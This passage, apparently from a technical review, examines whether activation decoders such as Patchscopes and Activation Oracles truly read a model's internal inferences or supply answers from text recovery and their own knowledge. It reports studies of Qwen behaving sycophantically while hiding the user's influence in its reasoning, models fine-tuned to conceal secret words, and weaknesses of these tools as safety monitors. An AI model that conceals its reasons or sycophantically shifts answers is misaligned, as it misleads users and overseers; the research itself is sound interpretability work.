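A correct reply is weak evidence about whether the inspected model or the decoder made the inference, since either could produce it. Wrong replies can be more informative. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B on the name "Will Smith" and asked a decoder to describe the activation on "Smith". Given the activation from layer 1, the decoder continued the word as "Smithsonian" and described a museum complex in Washington, but given the one from layer 3, it described the American actor and rapper. Similarly, for "Johnson" in "Dwayne Johnson", the decoder first gave the company Johnson & Johnson.

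The inspected model had read nothing about museums. After one layer, its activation probably contained little more than the token "Smith", and the decoder completed it into a familiar name. If a researcher had been looking for the Smithsonian, the same process would have looked like a successful decoding.

Nadella's name doesn't appear in the source prompt, so the decoder can't simply have copied it. But the decoder could still have derived the name, because the prompt identifies the answer for any reader with the right facts.

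The premise about what the decoder received is true of its inputs, but the decoder's own weights also store facts about companies. Its prompt can influence the reply too. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) notes that the Patchscopes prompt biases the output. It corrects for this by running the prompt once with nothing patched in, then measuring how much the activation raises or lowers each candidate word's probability relative to that run.

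Even the placeholder can affect the reply. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted activations for "Paris Hilton" at layer 7 or above, the decoder stopped describing her and produced phrases such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept". The decoder had already processed the placeholder "x" in its lower layers, and the tokens it wrote afterwards could still attend to the results of that processing.

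### From the reply to the contents of the activation

The decoder's reply $d$ depends on three things:

$$d = g_\theta(q, h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $q$ is the decoder prompt and $\theta$ denotes the decoder's weights. A researcher can test whether the reply depends on $h$ by inserting a different activation while keeping $q$ and $\theta$ fixed. If the reply changes from Nadella to Tim Cook, it depends on the activation. But this would happen whether the activations contained the names of the two chief executives or only the names of their companies. The swap therefore supports "the answer came from the activation" only in the sense that the activation determined which answer the decoder gave, not in the sense that it contained the answer.

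Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that computation after patching "can augment the representation with additional information". They claim only that a Patchscope shows whether information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation". That computation includes everything the decoder does after the insertion, including any reasoning.

Cutting off the source context guarantees that the decoder learns about the source prompt only through the activation. If the decoder reliably names Nadella after a question about Visual Basic and Cook after one about the iPhone, the activations must differ in some way relevant to the answer. The difference could be in the product, the company or the chief executive they encode.

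In an extreme case, all three premises hold even though the inspected model has computed nothing. Suppose "Microsoft" is a single token. A researcher saves its vector before the inspected model's first layer and inserts it before the first layer of an identical decoder, at the end of the prompt "The current CEO of". The decoder then runs exactly as it would on "The current CEO of Microsoft", and its reply may well be correct.

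To conclude that the activation contained the answer, a researcher must also assume that the decoder only put the activation's content into words and added no facts or reasoning of its own. This assumption may not hold even for decoders trained for the task. Barez and colleagues describe establishing whether such decoders explain the information in an activation or exploit shortcuts as an open technical challenge.

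### From the contents of the activation to an inference

Even if other evidence confirmed that the activation represented Nadella, the model might not have inferred the answer from the question. It could have added his name through attribute enrichment as soon as it retrieved Microsoft, regardless of the question. Or it could have seen the question and its answer in training and recalled Nadella directly.

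The final conclusion therefore also needs the premise that the model arrived at Nadella by combining the two facts in response to the question. A decoded reply can't establish this, because it would be the same in all of these cases.

### The two-hop experiment with Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the Visual Basic question in an experiment on two-hop queries. They started with a collection of single facts and joined every pair that shared a bridge entity, which gave 1,104 queries. They kept only the 46 queries for which Vicuna 13B could complete each fact separately, with the right answer among the next 20 tokens.

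Seven of the 46 go from a product to its company and then to the company's CEO. Another 33 go from a food to its country and then to that country's capital, largest city, language or currency. The other six end with someone's parent, such as the father of a company's CEO.

For each query, the researchers divided the text between two runs of Vicuna. In the Visual Basic example, the source prompt is "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and the decoder prompt is "The current CEO of". They saved the activation on the last token of the source prompt and inserted it, unchanged, at the last token of the decoder prompt. In the layers above the insertion, attention can bring information about "current CEO" to this position from the earlier tokens of the decoder prompt. The decoder then continues the text.

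They compared patching with giving the model the whole query as text, either as a plain prompt or with "Let's think step by step." added. In every case, the answer had to appear within 20 tokens. Patching counted as successful if *any* combination of source layer and decoder layer produced the answer. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so this allowed 1,600 combinations.

| Method | Attempts per query | Queries answered correctly |
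|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1 | 19.57% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 1 | 35.71% |
| Patching | 1,600 layer combinations | 50% |

The scores for plain prompting and patching correspond to 9 and 23 of the 46 queries. The score for step-by-step prompting doesn't match any whole number out of 46, so it may be based on a different total (15 out of 42 would give 35.71%). The 20-token limit also left little room for step-by-step reasoning.

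Plain prompting succeeded on only 9 queries, so patching must have succeeded on at least 14 where plain prompting failed. In these cases the decoder gave the correct answer even though the same model had not when it read the complete question. A decoder can therefore give a correct answer that the model failed to reach on its own.

The second hop, from Microsoft to Nadella, fairly clearly took place in the decoder's run, because only that run received the second relation. The source run received only the first, "company that created", and its prompt contained no request for a CEO. Enrichment might already have added Nadella to the activation along with Microsoft, but the decoder would still have had to pick out his name.

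The choice of queries also made this step easy for the decoder. The researchers kept a query only if Vicuna could complete both facts separately. The decoder was Vicuna, so it already had the second fact in a usable form.

Patching worked best when the researchers inserted the activation between layers 6 and 16 of the decoder, and activations from most source layers worked. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that later insertion fails because the decoder has already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position, so it can no longer apply "CEO of" to the inserted company. Their explanation assumes that the decoder itself applies the relation. If the activation already held Nadella in a readable form, late insertion should often have worked, since the decoder would only have had to produce the name. This evidence isn't conclusive, because late layers may be unable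 to read an activation from the middle of the model for other reasons.

Success was also more common when the decoder layer was no later than the source layer. The activation then passed through some layers a second time, which is the idea behind later "back-patching" experiments.

These points don't count against the experiment as Ghandeharioun and colleagues present it. Their abstract describes it as "multihop reasoning error correction", and a method for correcting errors is supposed to supply a step that the model missed. They call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that they relied on knowing how the queries were built. *Auto-Patching* (2025), a follow-up on multi-step questions, notes that someone has to split each query by hand, which may be impractical outside an experiment. The 50% score would be misleading only if read as an estimate of how often Vicuna had worked out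 the answer without stating it.

### Attribute extraction

Ghandeharioun and colleagues do present the "largest city" experiment described earlier as a way of reading activations. It covers twelve kinds of fact and 1,453 data points. For each fact, they took GPT-J's activations from five short Wikipedia passages that mention its subject.

In one task, naming a company's CEO, the Patchscope was right in 47.8% of cases and a trained linear probe in 5.0%, averaged over source layers. At first sight, the activations seem to contain the CEOs' names in a form that a probe cannot extract.

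However, the researchers kept only facts that GPT-J could complete when the same kind of prompt gave the subject as text. This sensibly excluded facts that the inspected model didn't know, but the decoder was also GPT-J, so it knew every fact in the test too. An activation that identified only the company could therefore be enough for a correct answer. The decoder would have scored 100% by construction if it had received the company's name as text, and it scored about 50% when an activation replaced the name.

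The probe's low score is also hard to interpret. Such a probe can only output answers that appeared in its training data. Most chief executives run one company, so when the researchers tested the probe on a new company, the right name was probably not among its options. Their results for capital cities support this explanation, since almost every country has a different capital and the probe scored exactly 0%, compared with 61.6% for the Patchscope. The CEO test therefore largely compares a probe that had little chance of outputting the right name with a decoder that had already learned it.

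The Patchscope's advantage over the probe was most consistent in early source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that this "does not mean the attribute is *explicitly* encoded", only that the model's computation can extract it from the activation without the original context. Decoder composition would also produce early success, because an activation from an early layer has been enriched little, and a decoder that receives it early can enrich it in its remaining layers. Consistent with this, the success rate was highest when both the source layer and the decoder layer were early or in the middle.

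Accuracy fell in later source layers. The researchers suspect that the attribute may still be present there but harder to access, because activations in these layers mainly serve to predict the next word. If so, a failure to decode an attribute is not good evidence that the model lacks it.

### The decoder's computing budget

How much reasoning a decoder can contribute depends on how much computation it can do after the insertion, which depends partly on the number of remaining layers. The logit lens, an older method, applies the model's output matrix directly to an activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues treat it as a Patchscope with insertion at the last layer. No layers remain after that, so the method can't retrieve another fact.

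Trained decoders are near the other extreme:

| Method | Layers before the activation is saved | Decoder layers after insertion | Total | Layers in an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on layer 15 of Llama-3-8B | 15 | 0 | 15 | 32 |
| LatentQA decoder on Llama-3-8B | 15 | 32 | 47 | 32 |
| Activation Oracle on Qwen3-8B | 18 | 34 | 52 | 36 |

An Activation Oracle for Qwen3-8B can therefore apply almost the whole network to an activation that has already passed through half of it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) still insert activations after the second layer. They found that their decoders for Qwen3-8B did worse when they replaced the placeholder's token vector instead.

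The number of layers matters because each hop takes some of them. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to answer questions with two, three or four hops without writing out any steps. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops. A decoder with nearly all its layers left should therefore have room for about as many hops as the inspected model has in a full run, in addition to any the inspected model has already made. But the training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, so a decoder may have enough layers to follow a chain of facts without having learned to do so.

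The remaining layers also affect conclusions about when a model reaches a prediction. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked how early a model has settled on its next token. They inserted each activation into the token-repeating prompt ("cat → cat; 135 → 135") at the layer it came from, and checked whether the decoder produced the model's eventual output. From layer 10 upwards this worked better than the logit lens and a trained variant of it, and the improvement reached 98% in layers 18 to 22. They note in an appendix that their method also does more computation than the other two. If the activation comes from layer 18 of a 40-layer model, the decoder has 22 layers left to finish the prediction. Success shows that those layers can reach the prediction from the activation, but the model may not have settled on the token by layer 18.

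The decoder prompt can also contribute to the answer by specifying the relation. Given the prompt "The current CEO of", the decoder can name the CEO from an activation that identifies Microsoft, even if nothing in the source prompt concerned chief executives. A general request for a description would not single out the CEO.

The decoder can also use the tokens it writes. Each new token takes another pass through the network, in which the decoder can attend to everything it has written so far. If it first writes "Microsoft", it can then use that word as an intermediate result. Li and colleagues give an example from a test in which the decoder had to name the company behind a product. The source text ended with "Dual-Shock", the name of a game controller, and the expected answer was Sony. The decoder continued with "4 Pro is a Sony exclusive", extending the product's name before it mentioned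 the company. The usual rule accepts the answer anywhere in the first 20 tokens, so this counts as a correct reading of the activation.

Restricting the reply to a single token would remove this workspace, but the decoder could still make a hop within its layers.

Finally, recent decoders receive more material to reason from. Bauer and colleagues obtained better results by inserting activations from five neighbouring layers together. They also tested the original Activation Oracle on questions about why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its average correctness score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one, and the higher score exceeded that of Qwen3-8B reading the full text. The extra activations may have contained more of the inspected model's conclusions, but they also gave the decoder more premises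 for drawing its own conclusions.

### Scoring over many layers

Counting an item as correct if any decoder layer produces the answer rewards guessing. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being right by luck, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 1% chance of success per attempt and 32 decoder layers, the chance of at least one success is about 27.5%. With the 1,600 layer combinations of the two-hop experiment, a chance of 1 in 2,300 per attempt would be enough to score 50%. Real attempts are not independent, because neighbouring layers tend to give similar outputs, so the true effect is smaller.

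Some answers are also easier to guess than others. In 33 of the 46 two-hop queries, the answer is a capital, a largest city, a language or a currency, and a decoder that names a few well-known ones will sometimes be right. The researchers did not report a control with activations from unrelated prompts, which would have measured how often such guesses succeed. However, successes were concentrated in decoder layers 6 to 16, a pattern that guessing alone would not obviously produce.

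Li and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts. They fine-tuned a Llama model on invented people whose attributes they had shuffled, so that a person's name gave no clue to their favourite sport or board game. Patchscopes, with 32 decoder layers to try, named the right sport for 24% of these people and the right game for 27%. An ordinary Llama model given 32 attempts at the same questions, but no activations, scored 19% on both. With a single attempt, a similar model without activations had scored 3% and 0%. Most of Patchscopes' apparent success could therefore have come from repeated guesses among a small number of common sports and games.

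Their results on real facts also depended heavily on the scoring. With every decoder layer allowed, and scores averaged over the first 15 source layers, Patchscopes named a country's currency in 31% of cases and an athlete's sport in 73%. With one source layer (15) and one decoder layer (0), the figures fell to 11% and 16%. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of repeated attempts, since layer 0 may be a poor place to insert an activation. The average score over six tasks also changed with how the researchers ran the code. It was 38% when they ran the layer combinations separately on parallel processors and 49% when they ran them in sequence.

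Searching the output for the answer string causes smaller errors of the same kind. Li and colleagues got one score slightly above zero on a dataset of invented names and attributes, and found that the expected answer had appeared inside a longer word.

The problem also affects estimates of when a model makes a hop. *Hopping Too Late* (2024), which uses Patchscopes to look for entities in two-hop queries, reports the average layer at which decoding first succeeds. This average falls when decoding succeeds in an early layer by luck or because the decoder completes the hop itself.

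One way to reduce guessing is to require several replies to agree, as Bauer and colleagues did on the secret-word test. A single decoder reply was correct 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten replies and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were correct, but only 19.4% of the items met this standard. Agreement is a good safeguard against lucky guesses but not against decoder composition, because a decoder that has learned who runs Microsoft can infer Nadella from Microsoft in all ten replies.

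## Decoders that recover the input text and answer from it

A decoder needs premises to make its own inferences, and the most complete premises are the words of the source prompt. Recovering those words from activations is called *text inversion*. A decoder that recovers "the company that created Visual Basic" can answer questions about the phrase as a reader would, for example by naming Microsoft.

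### How text inversion works

An activation contains traces of the source text, and the decoder's layers can convert them into a representation much like the one they would have built from the words. The decoder then answers the question in its prompt as it would a reading-comprehension question. It doesn't have to write out the recovered text, so the researcher sees only the answer.

Such answers look as if the decoder has successfully read the inspected model's conclusions, because they are often correct, change with the activation, and tend to improve when the decoder receives more activations.

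Some decoders are trained in part to recover input text from activations. More than half of an Activation Oracle's training examples require it to predict neighbouring tokens. Karvonen and colleagues never use the tokens whose activations they insert as targets, so the decoder can't simply read those off, but predicting the preceding tokens still trains it directly to recover text.

Bauer and colleagues see a similar problem in the LatentQA data, which asks detailed questions about an instruction. They think the answers are often hard to retrieve from activations, so the decoder learns little beyond text inversion and may learn to guess. They built a replacement from the inspected model's own written reasoning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first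 part but plausibly answerable from the inspected model's activations on it. Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the decoder's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

### How much text the activations retain

In principle, a model's activations determine its input completely. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume this for BERT. Nikolaou and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts produce different activations in language models that read from left to right. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof. The same paper points out that the remaining difficulty is computing the text efficiently, and the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary decoder can do so.

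Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, measured how much of a text a trained system can recover from one activation. They took the activation on the last token of 16-token Wikipedia passages and used a small trained network to convert it into input vectors for a language model, which then wrote out the passage. Using layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered about half the words. A judge model rated the match in topic at 0.91 out of 1 and in names and other entities at 0.74. Longer passages lost more of their exact wording but mostly kept their topic.

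"The company that created Visual Basic" is much shorter than 16 tokens, so a single activation at its end could retain most of what a decoder needs to answer from the text.

### A reader with only the text

Li and colleagues tested whether decoders do better than a model that only reads the source prompt. They looked for *privileged information*, which is available from the inspected model's activations but not from its input text or from questioning it. If a task requires privileged information, a model without access to those activations should do badly on it.

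The experiment used six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations of decoders, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. The inspected model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the decoders were two copies of it, one trained on LatentQA and the other used without training as a Patchscope. The comparison model was an ordinary copy that received the source text and the question as words. Answers again had to appear in the first 20 tokens.

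The text-only model and the LatentQA decoder both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B instead, the text-only model averaged 68%, the LatentQA decoder 61%, and Patchscopes 27%.

Llama's averages were equal, but the results differed between tasks. The LatentQA decoder did significantly better than the text-only model on athletes' positions (66% against 59%) and sports (84% against 76%), and significantly worse on foods and countries (45% against 58%, with only 36 items). The decoder's two better results could reflect privileged information. They could also come from the 20-token limit, because training on LatentQA teaches a model to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its tokens on a preamble.

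Li and colleagues conclude that these tasks can show whether processing has removed information about the input, but not whether the inspected model has added any, because a decoder that can tell which country or athlete the text was about may supply the answer itself.

### Answering from reconstructed text

The text-only result shows that the words are enough to answer the questions, but a decoder doesn't receive the words. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to answer the questions from it. They trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations. They then gave each reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama model that received no activations.

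With the activations of every token, the reconstructions were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's activation, a small reconstruction model called T5-Base scored 13 and the other reconstruction model, Llama, scored 6.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each task. T5-Base produced the reconstructions from one activation. The "one layer" column shows Patchscopes restricted to source layer 15 and a single insertion layer, while the column before it allows any of 32 insertion layers.

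| Task | Original text | LatentQA decoder | Text rebuilt from all activations | Patchscopes, any layer | Patchscopes, one layer | Text rebuilt from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 82 | 79 | 82 | 31 | 11 | 44 |
| Food and country | 58 | 45 | 59 | 21 | 9 | 25 |
| Athlete's position | 59 | 66 | 58 | 41 | 8 | 21 |
| Athlete's sport | 76 | 84 | 76 | 73 | 16 | 49 |
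| Product's company | 67 | 67 | 68 | 32 | 7 | 39 |
| Star's constellation | 43 | 41 | 42 | 28 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 | 38 | 10 | 31 |

When the reconstruction models received all the activations, answers based on the reconstructed text were as good as those based on the original text and, on average, as good as the LatentQA decoder's. The LatentQA decoder receives the same activations, so text inversion could account for nearly all of its success on these tasks.

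The result for one activation is more mixed. Reconstruction did worse than Patchscopes on average when Patchscopes could try every insertion layer, but about three times as well when Patchscopes could try only one. Li and colleagues write that reconstruction always does better when each method is limited to one layer, but their figures include a few exceptions, such as the constellations here. They also stopped training T5-Base after two days, before it had converged, so a better reconstruction model might recover more.

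The imperfect reconstructions may contain information that the inspected model retrieved. From the last activation of "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", T5-Base produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The name is wrong, but both are football (soccer) grounds, so a reader could still name the right sport. The reconstruction may have kept the sport because the inspected model had already added it to the activation through attribute enrichment. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the reconstruction models to reproduce the exact text. However, a reconstruction model that can't recover a name does best by guessing a similar one, and facts about the missing name would help it guess. The results with all activations don't have this weakness, since those reconstructions are nearly word for word.

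*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses text inversion deliberately. Its decoder writes out the source text, and a second model answers questions from that text alone. A person can then read the recovered text and see whether an error arose in reading the activation or in answering the question. After supervised training, the researchers trained the decoder further to favor reconstructions from which the second model could answer correctly. On questions about the gist and details of texts of up to 64 tokens, the system scored 61% with activations from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 48% for a LatentQA decoder and 42% for an Activation Oracle.

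Recovering the text first can work better than answering directly when the questions are about what the text contained. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new system, because the model that judged the final answers also supplied the rewards in training. The extra training made the output more repetitive. In 28% of the reconstructions, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

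### Tests in which the nearby text doesn't contain the answer

If a decoder relies on text inversion, it should fail when the recovered text doesn't contain the answer. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested this with the released Activation Oracle for Qwen3-32B, using activations from halfway up the model. They also wanted to find out whether the oracle is useful for safety work on realistic models.

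The researchers gave Qwen arithmetic problems and had it answer without written reasoning. Before Qwen answered, they asked the oracle which number it would give. In one version the oracle received activations from the whole prompt, and in another only those from the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn. The oracle gave the same few numbers, mostly 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369, and even when the problem was 1 + 1.

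Qwen may not yet have computed the answers to the long nested expressions in this test, which would have left the oracle nothing to read. That explanation is hard to believe for 1 + 1. The failure also counts against decoder composition here, because an oracle that recovered "1 + 1" from the prompt's activations could have done the sum itself. Jakkli and colleagues note that the correct number might have ranked just below the oracle's top answers, but they did not check.

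The next test used 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one version was complete and the other lacked essential information. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. The researchers picked 54 fragments of Qwen's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that didn't reveal whether the problem was complete. They then inserted the fragments from the complete version into Qwen's reasoning about the incomplete one, so the oracle received activations from identical tokens with different text before them.

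The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the fragments after a complete problem and 57% after an incomplete one. It gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and correctly named what was missing at most once. When the fragments came from Qwen's own reasoning about the incomplete problem, it reported missing information for 78% of them. The oracle therefore responded more to the words in the fragments than to whether the problem was complete.

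The test provides no separate evidence that the activations on these fragments encode the gap. Qwen may not represent it while writing "That means we only need to". Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for their own benchmark, say it may be impossible for any oracle to extract the information.

**Sycophancy.** Jakkli and colleagues also collected about 200 prompts on which Qwen changed its answer when the user expressed a preference, then justified the new answer in its written reasoning without mentioning the user. They compared ten prompts that included the user's preference with ten that didn't. They measured AUC, the probability that a sycophantic case gets a higher score than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The oracle reached 0.60 when it received activations from the whole response. It reached 0.55 at predicting which of the two answers Qwen was about to give. A probe on the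 same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers evaluated it on its own training data, which probably inflated the score.

Bauer and colleagues dispute the sycophancy result. They found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a similar task, the original oracle was right only half the time, but its AUC was 0.83 when they used the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" instead of the word it produced. They conclude that poor calibration largely explains the near-chance results. This accounts for Jakkli and colleagues' figures only if those came from the oracle's replies, since an AUC based on the underlying scores would not be affected by the bias.

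A conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), says text inversion cannot help on any of the three tasks. That is true if text inversion means only paraphrasing the words near the activation. But a decoder that recovered the whole prompt could find the user's hint or detect that the pool's dimensions were missing. The poor results therefore suggest that the oracle couldn't recover distant text well either.

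### Why a model changes course

The researchers got a less clear-cut result when they asked why Qwen was about to *backtrack*, meaning to stop and reconsider its reasoning. They collected 2,300 such moments where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. The oracle received activations from a few tokens around each moment and answered questions about what Qwen was missing, doubting or considering. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that another model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 100 remained, or roughly 5% of the total.

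The oracle had some information that the tokens lacked. A language model given only the text of those tokens got none of 181 cases right, though it got 51 right when it was also given the user's prompt.

To find out what kind of information this was, Jakkli and colleagues edited Qwen's earlier reasoning so that it had a different reason to backtrack. They did not change the tokens that supplied the activations. An oracle that read the reason from Qwen's internal state should then change its answer. Of 15 edited cases, the oracle's answer changed correctly in eight, stayed the same in five and changed incorrectly in two. In all eight correct cases, the new answer repeated a key word from just before the inserted activations.

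In one of these cases, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 is 391. In the original version it used the identity $(a-b)(a+b) = a^2 - b^2$, and the oracle's answer mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited version Qwen checked only the last digit, and the oracle's answer described the model as unsure about the result "beyond the last digit". Both times the activations came from a full stop and the word "Wait", neither of which mentions digits or identities, so the difference between the answers must have come from the activations. But the sentence just before these tokens stated that the check covered only the units digit, so the oracle could have produced its second answer just by recovering that sentence.

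Qwen's reason and the nearby wording changed together, so the experiment can't separate them. The sample was also small, partly because many edits made Qwen stop backtracking or backtrack for an unrelated reason. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not filter the edited cases for text inversion, and that repeating a nearby word may often be the easiest way to state a correct reason.

When given activations from 50 tokens, the original oracle did better on Bauer and colleagues' backtracking task than a model that read the full text. Text inversion alone can't easily explain this advantage, because the other model had the actual text. The advantage may partly come from the oracle's training in answering questions, which the other model lacked. Bauer and colleagues once trained a comparison model on the same tasks with text in place of activations, and it performed about as well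 as the oracle, but they consider that result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

### Positive results for the released oracles

Jakkli and colleagues also found tasks on which the oracle did better than a reader of the text. The clearest case involved steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a theme. They steered Qwen with a pirate vector so weakly that its text was nearly identical to what it wrote without steering. A language model that read this text detected nothing unusual, but the oracle's output mentioned "the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean".

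The text didn't mention pirates, so the oracle could not have produced this answer by recovering the text. The result shows that the oracle can describe a direction researchers added to the activations, but not that it can report an inference, because Qwen had not inferred anything about pirates.

The oracle also predicted the next tokens of Qwen's reasoning with an F1 score of 0.38 (1 is perfect) and the previous tokens with 0.45. A language model that saw the same tokens as text scored 0.30 and 0.20. Both tasks are close to the oracle's training, and predicting previous tokens is text inversion. The oracle's larger advantage on previous tokens is expected if it is good at recovering earlier text.

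Given four possible reasons for each change of course, the oracle chose the correct one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that received only the text of the same tokens. The test had 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

Jakkli and colleagues say their findings meaningfully lowered their opinion of the current oracles, though they may have evaluated the oracles wrongly or used them for the wrong things. They remain optimistic about the approach and suggest training oracles on reasoning text and teaching them to admit uncertainty. Vague answers made the evaluation harder throughout. In a sample of 77 answers about reasoning on varied problems, 49% were generic enough to fit almost any problem.

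### Failed answers and missing information

Negative results like these are weak evidence that the inspected model lacks the information. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an oracle on activations from text in which the model had already stated its answer. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 7 when asked more specifically, with the same activations, what the model was recommending. Both results were below the roughly 10 correct answers that the researchers had set in advance as a sign that the method worked.

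The text contained the answer in all 16 cases, so reliably recovering the text would have been enough for a perfect score. The oracle's ability to recover and use text evidently depends on how the question is worded. The same could be true of Jakkli and colleagues' questions.

A decoder can also learn to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word without saying it, then trained oracles on these copies. In the clearest condition, an oracle trained on the original model named the word in 94% of cases, oracles trained on copies with a different secret in 71%, and oracles trained on copies with the same secret in only 35%. Bersia and Gaintseva had expected training on a copy to make an oracle especially good at finding that copy's word. Linear probes could still find the word in the failing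 oracles' activations, so the information had reached these oracles but was lost before they answered.

### What text inversion does not explain

Text inversion can't explain correct answers that don't depend on the input text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, showed this with models trained to conceal a word. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four language models, one to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They ran all three copies on the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and described the activations with a decoder trained on the original model.

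At token positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. A decoder that only recovered the text would have given the same answers for all three copies, so the decoder must have picked up something that fine-tuning had added to the activations.

This is privileged information, but a secret word is a fixed trait of the model and not the result of a chain of reasoning.

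Text inversion also does not show that the inspected model failed to make an inference. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the text-only reader was a copy of the inspected model, so its correct answers show that the inspected model has the relevant facts and can use them when given the question. An activation can retain the words of a prompt and also contain a conclusion drawn from them, and a decoder could get the same answer from either.

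The inspected model is more likely to have drawn the conclusion if its own prompt requires it. In the attribute tasks, the question about the currency or the company appears only in the decoder prompt, so the inspected model did not need to answer it, although attribute enrichment might have supplied the fact anyway. When the inspected model's prompt contains "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic", the model must derive Nadella's name in some layer to complete the sentence correctly. Even then, a decoder that recovers the phrase from an early layer can produce the name before the inspected model has derived it.

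## Decoders that answer from their own knowledge

A decoder that has recovered the words "the company that created Visual Basic" from an activation still has to identify the company. The activation may contain the answer because the inspected model has already retrieved it. If the activation doesn't contain it, the decoder can retrieve the answer from its own weights.

### Two models with the same facts

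Most decoders start as copies of the inspected model. A copy uses nearly the same internal coordinates, so it can process the inserted activations with little or no training. But it also stores much the same facts, so a correct reply doesn't show which of the two models retrieved the fact.

A correct answer is easier to interpret when only one of the models knows the fact:

| Inspected model knows the fact | Decoder knows the fact | Where a correct answer came from |
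|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either model |
| Yes | No | The activation, or a lucky guess |
| No | Yes | The decoder |
| No | No | A lucky guess |

An experiment that gives the two models different facts is a *knowledge conflict test*.

A decoder from another model family can still answer questions about well-known facts from its own knowledge, since any recent language model can name the currency of New Zealand. Using one also makes activations harder to read. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral-8B on the LatentQA data to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 20% on their six attribute tasks, while a Llama decoder scored between 41 and 84%. Given the activations from a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, the Ministral decoder answered that the dish came from Japan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might improve these results.

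### Censored topics

Jakkli and colleagues encountered the problem of shared knowledge when they used Activation Oracles on censored topics. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, gives false answers about politically sensitive subjects or refuses to discuss them, although it has learned the facts. The researchers hoped to get these facts from an oracle. They asked Qwen about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and then questioned the oracle about Qwen's activations.

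The oracle distinguished sensitive topics from ordinary ones every time and revealed censored information. However, it was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts. An ordinary copy of Qwen, given the conversation as text, did about as well on most prompts and gave more detail than the oracle about Falun Gong and the Uyghurs.

The researchers then ran the oracle without any activations. It revealed censored information more readily than it had with them, and its answers about Falun Gong and Tiananmen were sometimes better. The researchers suggest that training the oracle to answer questions about hidden instructions and model behaviour had partly undone Qwen's censorship. Three prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the oracle didn't need activations to produce such answers. Its disclosures are therefore poor evidence that Qwen was retrieving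 the censored facts while refusing to state them.

### PersonaQA: facts about invented people

Li and colleagues designed a dataset called PersonaQA to separate the two models' knowledge. It describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Two language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these texts to produce the inspected model. They did this separately for three versions of the dataset:

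| | Natural | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mohammad Aziz | Mohammad Aziz | Gravos Brixuna |
| Country | Pakistan | France | Veloria |
| Drink | Kashmiri chai | Pisco sour | High Mountain Martini |
| Sport | Cricket | Skiing | Zephyrball |
| Board game | Scrabble | Ticket to Ride | Lexical Read |

In the natural version, the attributes suit the name, so a model with no information about the person can often guess them. The shuffled version keeps the names but reassigns the attributes, so the names no longer indicate the attributes. In the fantasy version, the researchers invented both the names and the attributes.

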